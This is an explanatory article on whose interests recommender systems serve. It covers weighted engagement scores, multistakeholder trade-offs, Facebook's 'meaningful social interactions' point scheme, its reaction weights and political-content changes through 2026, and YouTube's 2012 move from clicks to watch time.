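# Whose goals recommender systems serve: conflicts among users, creators, advertisers and platform owners

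## What a recommender maximises and who has a stake in it

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for each person from a pool too large to look through. The items may be posts, videos, songs, news stories, hotels, job openings or advertisements. A large platform usually runs several recommenders. One orders the main feed, while others suggest accounts to follow, sort comments or choose which notification to send.

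The earliest of these systems date from the mid-1990s. GroupLens, a tool for Usenet discussion forums, asked readers to rate each post with a single keystroke and used the ratings of like-minded readers to predict what a person would rate highly. Most people would not rate everything they read. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, in a summary of a 2020 workshop, recounts that designers therefore turned to things users did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product. Such recorded behaviour is usually called engagement. Later systems combined clicks, comments, watch time and much other behaviour into a single number.

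At least four parties have a stake in that number: the users who look at the feed, the creators who supply its content, the advertisers who pay to appear in it, and the platform owner, who decides how to compute it. Each screen can show the items in only one order, and these parties would not all choose the same one.

### How a feed is built

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, divides recommendation into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation quickly narrows the remaining pool, which can contain billions of items, to those that might interest the user, using little computation. Ranking scores each candidate for that user at that moment. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for secondary reasons, such as to avoid showing the same source five times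 in a row.

LinkedIn's feed follows this outline closely. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers candidate posts from several sources, predicts how likely the member is to take various actions on each post, ranks the posts by a weighted combination of these predictions, and applies business rules to the ranked list. The actions include a "long dwell", which means staying on a post beyond a set time that depends on the type of post, and a contribution, which means a like, comment or share. The model bases its predictions on up to 1,000 posts that LinkedIn recently showed the member and what the member did about each one, and it must produce them within a few hundred milliseconds.

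Advertisements usually enter the feed through a separate process. X (formerly Twitter) documents a module in its published ranking code that only inserts and positions ads, keeping track of sensitive content nearby. The single list a user sees therefore combines posts ordered by predicted engagement with ads that another process selected for other reasons.

### The ranking score and who sets its weights

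The core of the ranking stage is a short formula:

score = (weight₁ × predicted probability of action₁) + (weight₂ × predicted probability of action₂) + …

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give this as the formula for Instagram Feed, whose engineers call it a value model. (The working version also multiplies some groups of terms together, and a few of the predictions are quantities such as expected seconds of viewing.)

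Suppose a platform predicts only likes and comments. A holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like from a user and a 0.5% chance of a comment. A quarrelsome post has a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment. If a like has weight 1 and a comment weight 2, the photo scores 0.11 and the quarrelsome post 0.08, so the photo ranks first. If the platform raises the comment weight to 20, the photo scores 0.20 and the quarrelsome post 0.44. The order flips once the comment weight passes 4, even though the posts and the user are unchanged.

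A predicted probability can be right or wrong, and the platform finds out within seconds. A weight of 20 on comments is somebody's judgement of how much a comment is worth, rather than a prediction. Setting the weights is one of the main ways to build a choice between parties into the system, and deciding which actions to predict is another.

Chen and colleagues explain that Instagram tunes the weights in its ranking formula by Bayesian optimisation, a search method that tries out settings on live users, fits a statistical model to the results and uses the model to choose the next settings. The search aims to improve a handful of "north-star" metrics, so people choose the metrics rather than setting the weights directly. Among the measures that Meta, Instagram's owner, treats as core are the number of sessions and the number of people who use the app each day. Hertel and colleagues report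 that LinkedIn tracks time spent and the volume of likes, comments and reshares. Adding a term to Instagram's formula is a configuration change that takes hours to ship and can be undone just as quickly.

The same weight can also have different effects for different viewers. On Instagram, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often the viewer has liked things in the past, which means much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habit rather than the post. For someone who likes nearly everything, likes outweigh the other signals on every candidate post. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the raw prediction and add a separately weighted term for how far it exceeds the viewer's baseline. They tested six such terms on live traffic, and using both the raw prediction and the added term did better than using either alone in 11 of 13 comparisons. This method accounts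 for viewers' habits, but it still relies only on their behaviour.

The formula does not require this. Moehring and colleagues note that a platform can also predict and weight qualities of the item, such as how informative or toxic it is, and the answer a user would give to a survey question about it. They also describe systems in which a neural network produces the score directly. The designers of these systems still set weights, but they do so in the training labels, by first assigning a value to each kind of behaviour in the data.

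Engagement still dominates partly for commercial reasons, because more time on the platform means more ads seen and more data for targeting them. But Partnership on AI notes that engagement also drives recommendations at the BBC, a public broadcaster. Its explanation is that nobody uses a system that produces no engagement.

### What people do and what they say they want

A stated preference is what people say they want when asked, while a revealed preference is what an observer infers they want from their behaviour. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preference, which has practical advantages for platforms. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, observe that platforms can quickly turn behaviour into a measure of usefulness without asking users for anything. *Compass* (2026), a paper on correcting feeds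 with users' own reflections, cites evidence that behaviour-based feeds also retain users longer than chronological ones.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a bowl of potato chips to explain the weakness of inferring what people want from what they consume. A guest at a party empties the bowl without quite meaning to. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, but the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. The same inference would have been fine if the bowl had held salad.

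They model each user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treat the reflective side's preferences as the real ones. After each item, there is a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive side and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. A user who already wants to leave therefore still consumes p/(1−p) more items on average. That is one item when p is 0.5 and nine when p is 0.9, each taking time the user would rather have spent elsewhere. In either case the platform sees a longer session, as it would if the content had improved.

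Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare. Even with no advertisers to please, it can make users worse off by misjudging what they want. So people can regret using a feed even when its owners' goals don't conflict with theirs, and removing the ads would not necessarily fix it.

The evidence on how far the two kinds of preference differ is mixed. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the news interests that 698 people had declared with what they clicked. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their declared interests, compared with 62% when the lists of interests were shuffled among users. People seemed to know their main interest but were vague about the rest. The overlap between everything they declared and their whole set of top categories was low, at 0.23 on a scale where 1 means identical lists, against 0.16 for shuffled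 lists.

Kim and colleagues studied quality instead of topic. Their 20 participants, aged 19 to 24, said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a ratings company, scores as unreliable. When asked to assemble a feed for an invented person, they chose better sources than those in an engagement-maximising version, and they found their own feed more satisfying. The researchers had selected people whose engagement didn't match their stated preferences, so the study doesn't show how common this gap is. People also may not enjoy for themselves what they prescribe for someone else.

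Measures of stated preference also have problems. Too many surveys tire people out, those who answer differ from those who don't, and platform staff at Partnership on AI's workshop reported that only one or two percent of their users ever adjust a control. Stated preferences can also be hard to distinguish from behaviour. Moehring and colleagues class a purchase as a stated preference, yet people buy on impulse, and a comment may come from someone who loved the post or hated it. In practice, platforms that use surveys train a model to predict the answers and add the prediction to the ranking score as one more term. The weight they give that term determines how much the ranking reflects what users say rather than what they do.

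### The parties and what each of them wants

Research on "multistakeholder" recommendation has its own terms for the groups with a stake in the outcome. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest list and applies it to a hypothetical music service. The table below follows that list, with a separate row for advertisers.

| Party | Name in the literature | What it wants | How one might measure it |
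|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Consumers | Enjoyment, well-being, discovery | Ratings, reviews, sharing |
| Creators and publishers | Providers | Income, an audience | Exposure, revenue, consumption trends |
| Advertisers | Providers who pay | Access to likely buyers | Value of each showing, against bid and budget |
| Platform owner | System | Revenue, loyal customers | Revenue, retention |
| Songwriters behind a recording | Upstream stakeholders | Royalties, recognition | Royalties, playlist inclusion |
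| Concert venues | Downstream stakeholders | Ticket sales | Ticket and merchandise sales |
| Regulators and others outside | Third parties | Protection, non-discrimination | Fairness and representation measures |

*Recommending With, Not For* (2025) also counts the "subjects" of an item, such as a community that a news story describes, as stakeholders, although they may never open the app.

The interests of those with a stake in a recommender overlap as well as clash. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) uses a hotel-booking site as an example. A guest has two goals, a low price and a central location. Hotel owners want as many suitable guests as possible to see their listings. The site earns a commission on each booking, so it gains by nudging guests towards slightly more expensive rooms. But it also needs to give some exposure to hotels that rarely reach the top of the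 list, or they will leave the site.

Some of the measures in the table are much easier to collect than others. A platform records billions of clicks automatically, but measuring well-being requires a survey, and measuring a songwriter's reputation takes even longer. Burke and colleagues point out that the usual research datasets hold little or no information about anyone but the consumer. A goal that isn't measured can't be given a weight in the formula, so the parties whose goals are easiest to measure start with an advantage without anyone having to argue for it.

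Economists use the word principal for the party on whose behalf an agent acts. Legally and practically, a recommender's principal is its owner. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) notes that one organisation builds the system, so the system trivially represents that organisation's interests. Who the principal should be is a separate question with several rival answers. The paper also provides a test of whether a ranking serves the user alone. If a user prefers item i to item j, a purely user-oriented system must score i at least as high as j. If the owner promotes j above i to benefit j's supplier or its own margin, the ranking fails this test and the score no longer predicts what the user would like, though the list may still be labelled "Recommended for you".

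### One formula, two kinds of outcome

A toy example with two parties shows how a weighted score settles a conflict. Item A is worth 9 to users and 1 to advertisers, while item B is worth 1 to users and 9 to advertisers. The platform puts weight w on users and 1−w on advertisers, where w is between 0 and 1. A scores 9w + (1−w) = 1 + 8w, and B scores w + 9(1−w) = 9 − 8w. Both score 5 at w = 0.5.

Suppose the platform can also show a compromise, item C, which is worth 6 to each party and so scores 6 whatever the weight. The platform then shows A when w is above 0.625, B when w is below 0.375, and C in between, even though C is neither party's first choice. If C were worth only 4 to each party, the platform would never show it, because the better of A and B always scores at least 5.

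| Weight on users | Score of A | Score of B | Shown if C is (6, 6) | Shown if C is (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.4 | 6.6 | B | B |
| 0.45 | 4.6 | 5.4 | C | B |
| 0.55 | 5.4 | 4.6 | C | A |
| 0.70 | 6.6 | 3.4 | A | A |

With the poor compromise, raising the weight from 0.45 to 0.55 moves users from an item worth 1 to an item worth 9, and advertisers from 9 to 1. The same change has no effect with the good compromise. So one formula can produce a steady, middling result or an abrupt swing, depending on which items are available.

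People often complain that competing goals make recommenders lurch back and forth. In the example, this happens only if something keeps pushing the weight w across the threshold, such as an owner who reacts to a scandal one year and to a weak quarter the next. Another common complaint is that recommenders serve items nobody much likes. But the middling item in the example is not necessarily a bad outcome, since at (6, 6) it is worth 12 in total, while A and B are each worth 10.

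The trade-off frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the set of outcomes in which no party can gain without another losing. All three items lie on it, even the version of C worth (4, 4), because moving from C to A or B leaves one party worse off. But that version of C never gets the highest weighted score. This hardly matters for a long feed, because alternating A and B gives each party an average of 5, which is more than the 4 they would get from C. It matters more when there is only one slot, such as a single notification.

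Real platforms face the same trade-off. In *A Multistakeholder Recommender Systems Algorithm for Allocating Sponsored Recommendations*, Malthouse, Vakeel and colleagues (2019) score each item as γ × user utility + (1−γ) × ad revenue, where γ corresponds to w. As γ rises from almost zero, users may gain a lot at first while revenue barely falls, or revenue may drop sharply while users gain little. The first outcome arises when the platform has many near-substitutes, so that it can swap one sponsored item for another that pays almost as much and suits the user better. Using data from an online grocer, they found that they could raise user utility at a small cost in ad revenue. However, good compromises are easier to find in a shop with thousands of similar products, and the user utility in the study is a model's estimate.

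Malthouse and colleagues also raise a difficulty that doesn't show up in the toy example. Ad revenue is measured in dollars, while user utility may be a predicted star rating or a probability of purchase. Before adding the two, someone must rescale them or decide how many dollars a point of user satisfaction is worth. That decision has the same effect as choosing γ but attracts less notice.

### Limits and auctions

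Instead of adding goals together, a platform can maximise one subject to a hard limit on another. If it does the best it can for users while giving advertisers at least 4, it picks the (4, 4) compromise, which no choice of weights could select. Small changes to a limit can cause large changes in the outcome too. If the advertisers' minimum rises to 5, only B qualifies, and users get 1 instead of 4.

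Burke and colleagues reproduce a simulation in which the system recommends the most profitable items among those whose predicted rating for the user exceeds some minimum. Profit is highest with the minimum at 4.5. At 4.9 there are too few candidates to find profitable ones, and at 3.0 there are plenty, but users reject many of them. The minimum gives users some protection, but the owner sets it at the level that earns the most, so the relevance users get depends on how readily they reject bad recommendations. Minimums can also protect suppliers. Jannach mentions job sites that must give every paid listing a minimum number of relevant viewings. Abdollahpouri and colleagues warn that the computation such methods require grows exponentially with the number of constraints.

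Platforms usually sell paid slots by auction. Advertisers bid to appear before a particular person, and in the common second-price form, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An advertiser then does best by bidding what showing the ad is worth to it. If ads A, B and C had bids of 1, 9 and 4, B would win and pay 4. Users don't bid, so their interests count only to the extent that advertisers pay more to reach people who are likely to want the product.

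Search engines reduce this effect. *Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Burke and Abdollahpouri, 2017) describes how Google ranked search ads by the bid multiplied by a quality score. If we use value to users as the quality score, A and B each score 9 and C scores 16, so multiplying ranks the balanced item first, whereas adding did not. According to the paper, Google used its formula to maximise its own expected revenue, because an ad that nobody clicks earns nothing, however high the bid.

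A recommender can also combine weighted scores with constraints. Malthouse and colleagues' scheme calculates the weighted score for every user-item pair, sorts the pairs from highest to lowest, and works down the list until each user has a full set of recommendations. As it does so, it caps the number of sponsored items per user and keeps each advertiser within its budget.

*Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) extends the idea to ordinary posts, in a model where users bid for their own posts to appear in other people's feeds. One of its comparison feeds maximises the reader's welfare. When another post would leave the reader worse off, that feed shows something dull if it can, so that the reader will close the app, which advertisers would probably not want.

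### From a research label to an evaluation method

Commercial platforms were balancing these interests long before academics named the practice. Most academic work judged a recommender by how accurately it predicted one user's taste, partly because early research systems recommended forum posts and films and weren't involved in sales. Two lines of work considered more than one party. Studies of dating and job sites had to account for both sides, since a recommendation there succeeds only if both agree. Economists, following Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole in the early 2000s, had also developed a theory of businesses that bring two groups together and often charge only one of them. A standard example is the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, which charges restaurants for each reservation but is free for diners.

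The term "multistakeholder recommendation" dates from 2017, according to Burke and colleagues. That year, Burke and Abdollahpouri sorted systems by whose interests they considered, and found that researchers had seriously studied only two of the eight personalised designs in their scheme, leaving the platform's own interests aside. The survey by Abdollahpouri and colleagues then set out the field's definitions and open problems.

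The 2025 framework of Burke and colleagues, which grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, is for evaluating existing systems of this kind rather than designing new ones. It has four stages: identifying the stakeholders, finding out from them what they value, turning those values into metrics, and combining the metrics if a single verdict is needed. In its music example of the third stage, an artist wants to build an audience. The current audience is defined as everyone who played the artist more than a set number of times in the past month. The metric is the number of people outside that audience who were recommended one of the artist's songs and listened to the end, divided by the size of the audience. A low figure means the recommender is bringing in few new listeners. A click count wouldn't show this because it includes clicks from new and existing fans alike.

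Burke and colleagues offer four options for the last stage: weights, limits (both also used earlier), the distance from the trade-off frontier, or a model that learns from experts' judgements of which system did better overall. The researchers want stakeholders to help settle the trade-offs. An outsider can also use the method to audit a system whose owner never consulted anyone, although the owner holds most of the data.

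Practice lags well behind, and Burke and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners said they had little leeway to consult stakeholders broadly, even when they thought it worthwhile. *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (2025) attempts such consultation for digital archives and reports that turning values into concrete metrics remains hard even there, where there is little commercial pressure. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) simulates consumers who can move between competing recommenders when they are dissatisfied, and *Fair Agents* (2026) sketches a design in which separate AI agents represent users, providers and third parties. None of this work changes who sets the weights on a commercial feed or gives creators a way to influence those weights other than by adapting what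 they make.

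## Facebook's News Feed: repeated changes to what counts as meaningful

Facebook's News Feed is the scrolling list of posts people see when they open the app. Outsiders know an unusual amount about the weights it used in the past to rank posts because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021. A group of 17 news organisations obtained redacted copies, now known as the Facebook Papers.

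The papers consist of memos, research notes and comments by staff. They record what employees measured and argued about, which is only part of the information executives had when they made decisions. The newspapers that reported on the papers also had a stake in the feed as publishers. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, had a commercial agreement to supply Facebook with news.

### The points system of 2018

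Comments, likes and reshares declined through 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz, reports that staff feared users would eventually leave. Teams studied the problem and suspected that professional video contributed to it, but they "never really figured out why metrics declined", as one data scientist later wrote.

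Facebook responded by rebuilding the feed around "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Each interaction with a post earned points, and the ranking favoured posts likely to earn many. Staff put the first version together in just over a month at the end of 2017. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article based on the leaked notes, gives the scale for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
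|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give different figures for event replies but agree on the rest. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

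A significant comment between strangers was therefore worth 9 points. If a friend's like counted in full, 50 friends who liked a holiday photo would earn it 50 points, while ten strangers arguing under a post, with one significant comment each, would earn it 90. The multipliers favoured friends, but the gap between 1 point for a like and 30 for a significant comment could easily outweigh them.

To justify the point values, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's own friends, but reshares still earned 5 or 30 points.

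Staff also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes and others extra comments, and used the results to predict how many original posts people would later write. The weights therefore partly reflected what users said they valued and partly what would get them to post again, which was the company's concern. An angry comment earned the same 30 points as a kind one of the same length, and Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the survey did not appear to ask about the content of posts or comments.

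Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being, citing research that passive viewing was worse for people than interacting. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, described the aim as "connecting with people" rather than "consuming media in isolation". Fortune (2018) reported at the end of January 2018 that feed changes had cut time spent on Facebook by roughly 5%, and that executives had defended the changes to investors.

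Facebook seems to have believed that protecting users' well-being was also good for business. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" to users and also gave a business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." The leaked material doesn't show that the company's talk of well-being was a pretence.

### How each party responded

The change worked by Facebook's own measures. Metz quotes a staff note from November 2019 that called it "beneficial for most metrics", including daily users and revenue. Hagey and Horwitz report that it slowed the fall in comments without stopping it. But the benefit was uneven and didn't last. In April 2018 staff found that the change was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by September Facebook was adding more video to the feed in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that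 MSI no longer increased visits and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, but when data scientists surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

Publishers lost readers, as Facebook had warned they might. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 12% at ABC News compared with the previous six months, though Facebook may not have caused all of the decline. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was doing best. He cited a BuzzFeed list mocking white people, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Videos and articles about animals or self-care struggled. Peretti said his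 staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Peretti had an obvious interest in the matter, but Facebook's researchers found evidence that supported him. In November 2018 they reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and they found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and sites.

Political parties in Europe made a similar complaint. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and it is easier to blame an algorithm than to admit choosing to be negative. But a party that believes attacks reach more people has a reason to attack even if it has misjudged the effect. US Republicans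 had a different complaint. In June 2018 they met Facebook executives to object to the changes, which Donald Trump's digital strategist, Brad Parscale, later described as a cover for reducing the spread of conservative video.

Staff focused on reshares, where they found a great deal of misinformation and abuse. One proposed fix was to remove "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Facebook removed the boost for civic and health posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other posts. According to Stepanov, he was open to a test but wouldn't launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This is one participant's summary of one meeting, but it is unusually direct evidence that MSI had priority over reducing misinformation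 and abuse.

Facebook disputed the harsher interpretations of MSI. A spokeswoman told CNN that it was not a "sea change", since the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. She also said Facebook had tested three strengths of the new scale on some users before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people would find ways to exploit any such system and that a dedicated team worked to limit the damage. The tests could show how users reacted over a short period, but were unlikely to show how publishers and political parties would behave after months of learning what the new ranking rewarded.

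### The angry reaction, from five points to zero

In 2017 Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes, on the reasoning that picking an emoji took more effort than a like and showed stronger feeling. An employee asked whether this would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, as Nieman Lab (2021) recounts. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post article, trace what happened next:

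| Date | Weight of "angry" (like = 1) | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Gave all emoji reactions the same weight |
| 2018 | 4 | Cut all of them equally |
| April 2019 | 4 | Began demoting posts with disproportionately many angry reactions |
| July to late 2019 | 4 | Turned down staff proposals for a lower weight |
| 2020 | 1.5 | Cut all reactions equally |
| September 2020 | 0 | Raised "love" and "sad" to 2 |

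By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, abusive posts and low-quality news. A proposal to value reactions differently nearly took effect worldwide that year, but Facebook dropped it. A staff member later wrote that the company had chosen the cautious option because it preferred not to distinguish between emotions. Later research showed that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. Staff also considered public relations, asking the communications team whether a value of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable", according to a July 2020 document that Metz quotes.

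After Facebook cut the weight to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook didn't change. If that is right, Facebook could have made users better off at least a year earlier with no measurable loss to itself, so the old weight had not been a compromise between their interests and its own. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes that autumn, when Facebook also stopped counting a comment consisting of a single full stop as 15 likes.

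The Cato Institute objected to the Post's emphasis on anger, noting that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often. The totals support this. In a typical week, users clicked "like" 63 billion times, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. At five points per reaction, "love" would produce 55 billion points and "angry" about 2 billion, less than 2% of the total for the three. But a feed scores each post separately, and the angry clicks clustered on particular kinds of post, so they can still determine whether a false story about vaccines reaches the top.

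### Live video and scores without a ceiling

Facebook often gave high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. Live video had the most extreme multiplier, which could reach 600. Staff wrote that this had contributed to the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos. Immediately after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook capped the multiplier at 60 as one of its emergency "Break the Glass" measures. Merrill and Oremus say the company had previously undone these safety measures, so the cap may have existed before and lapsed. Facebook did not answer their questions about it.

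Large multipliers also weakened the company's attempts to demote harmful posts. A typical post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Facebook usually penalized a suspect post by halving its score, which left a post with a billion points far above typical posts and still at the top of the feed.

### News and politics, 2018 to 2026

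The 2018 rebuild favoured friends over publishers' pages, but it may not have made the feed less political. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) analysed posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. They conclude that the political share of posts rose sharply after the change because the number of non-political posts fell. However, they measured what these pages and groups posted, not what Facebook showed users.

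Three years later, Facebook began deliberately reducing political content in the feed. Soon after the Capitol riot, Zuckerberg told investors that he wanted to "turn down the temperature", according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook will now start reducing the amount of political content* (2021). Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced the first tests that February in *Political Content in Feeds*, and later added dated updates. Stepanov had earlier briefed Zuckerberg on reshares. In August 2021 Facebook began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, and more to the chance that a user would react badly to them. It applied the lower weights worldwide in July 2022. In April 2023 it said it was relying more on surveys about which posts people found informative or worth their time.

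The stated reason was that users had asked for less politics, which Meta (the name of Facebook's parent company since October 2021) estimated made up about 3% of what they saw. The change had a large effect on news. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, examined over five million posts by 40 US news organisations. Reactions to these posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, a far bigger drop than after the 2018 change. Over the same period, reactions to 21 other large pages, such as Walmart's and the NFL's, rose by 78%.

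News organisations kept posting, but fewer people saw their posts. Talaga and colleagues inferred this from reactions, which are an indirect measure of how many people saw a post, though they checked them against view counts. They also ruled out a shrinking user base and a general loss of interest in news as explanations for the decline.

Meta also withdrew from news in other ways. It briefly blocked news in Australia in 2021, blocked it in Canada from 2023 in response to a law requiring platforms to pay publishers, and closed Facebook's News tab in 2024.

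On 7 January 2025, weeks after Trump won a second term, Meta announced that it would bring political content back. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) called for a return to the company's "roots around free expression" and complained that governments and established media had pushed for more and more censorship. Meta also loosened its rules on speech about immigrants and transgender people. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* described the changes as a concession to conservatives. Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality outlets, although their data end only five weeks after the announcement.

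The new policy has lasted. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, commits the company to treating political posts more like other posts and allows it to recommend them from accounts users don't follow. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) lists the pages that reached the most Americans in the second quarter of 2026. The conservative commentator David J Harris Jr. came first, with 139 million viewers, followed by Fox News, the New York Post and ABC News. The top 20 pages together drew only 1.6% of views, so the list is weak evidence of what a typical feed contains.

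News organisations can reach people on Facebook again, but the return of political content did not restore traffic to their sites. In the same quarter, posts with a link to an outside site made up 1.1% of views, down from just under 13% in Meta's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021).

In October 2026, Meta denied political bias in Brazil's presidential campaign after a ruling by the electoral court (ABC News, *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil*, 2026). It admitted to a one-hour advertising shutdown and a view-count fault affecting President Lula's accounts (Morales, *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias*, 2026).

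Meta said in November that news was "very likely" to return to its platforms in Canada (MobileSyrup, *Meta says news 'very likely' to return to its platforms in Canada*, 2026). *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Meta official who expected trade talks with the United States to settle the matter, and interprets the remark as a pressure tactic. The minister responsible would not discuss any talks with Meta (Global News, *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says*, 2026).

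### Reversals and one-way corrections

Some of these changes reversed earlier ones, while others moved consistently in one direction. The table lists each change beside the pressure that preceded it, though that pressure may not have caused the change.

| Change | Later reversed? | Pressure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for friends, 2018 | Largely, by 2026 | Users' falling activity; criticism over Russian interference in the 2016 election |
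| Lower weight for "angry", 2018–2020 | No; still zero in October 2021 | Staff research; users' dislike of angry reactions |
| Cap on live video, 2021 | Unknown | The Capitol riot |
| Less politics, 2021–2022 | Yes, in January 2025 | User surveys; criticism after the riot |
| News block in Canada, 2023 | Under discussion in November 2026 | A law on paying publishers |
| More politics, 2025 | No | Trump's election; conservative complaints |

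Facebook adjusted its News Feed weights constantly, but most of the adjustments were not swings between groups with competing interests. The clearest reversal was in political content, which Facebook reduced from 2021 and increased from 2025, but a single reversal is too few to call an oscillation. The weight on the angry reaction fell in steps and stayed down, as one would expect if people had discovered a mistake and were slow to fix it.

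The difference between the two cases suggests why some changes last. Removing the angry reaction from the score did not measurably reduce activity, so nobody inside the company had a reason to bring it back. Meta limited political content after one public controversy and lifted the limits when the political climate changed. Publishers complained throughout, and their emails circulated among staff, but none of the changes in the table restored their lost traffic. Advertisers, who supplied nearly all of Facebook's revenue, hardly appear in the leaked debates about these weights.

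The other large reversal, which attracted less attention, was a shift from friends' posts toward posts from strangers. In 2021, 57% of the posts that Americans saw came from family and friends. In the second quarter of 2026, friends' posts accounted for 20.2% of views, and posts from accounts, pages and groups with no connection to the user accounted for 36.6%. Meta's categories may have changed in between, but the direction is clear. Zuckerberg had rebuilt the feed in 2018 to bring friends together, but in early 2019 the ranking team recommended something close to this shift as a better way to increase visits.

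## YouTube: viewers, video makers and advertisers pulling on one system

YouTube pays many of its video makers a share of advertising revenue. On a standard video, the creator receives 55% and YouTube keeps the rest. Advertisers' decisions therefore directly affect creators' incomes, and creators change what they film in response. At Facebook, by contrast, advertisers hardly figured in the staff's debates about weights.

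YouTube has had no leak on the scale of the Facebook Papers, so most of what outsiders know about its objectives comes from the company. The fullest account is *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) by Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering who had worked on the system for over a decade. Goodrow says there is no set formula to publish, because the importance of each signal depends on the viewer. For example, if someone shares every video they watch, even those they rate one star, the system gives their shares little weight.

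### From clicks to watch time, 2012

YouTube's early recommendations rewarded clicks. Viewers click before seeing a video, so creators could get clicks with a title and thumbnail alone. Goodrow describes a tennis fan who opens several promising videos while looking for Wimbledon highlights, but finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match. The system counted each of those clicks as a success even though the video disappointed the viewer.

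YouTube began giving more weight to watch time in its suggested videos in March 2012 and in its search results that October. *YouTube search, now optimized for time watched* summed up the test results as "less clicking, more watching". Views dropped by 20% immediately, according to Goodrow. Softpedia reported that the average time spent on each video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95 minutes, although total viewing time fell at first. But YouTube said in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* that watch time had grown 50% a year since the change.

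Goodrow says the company accepted fewer views to give viewers more value. YouTube's own post from the time, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, adds a commercial reason: households still watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had "a lot of growing to do". On its UK creator blog (2012), the company told creators that watch time would open up more revenue for them too. Softpedia noted that advertisers were not keen to appear beside videos built to attract clicks. The change therefore suited viewers, advertisers and YouTube, at the expense of creators whose main skill was making thumbnails that attracted clicks.

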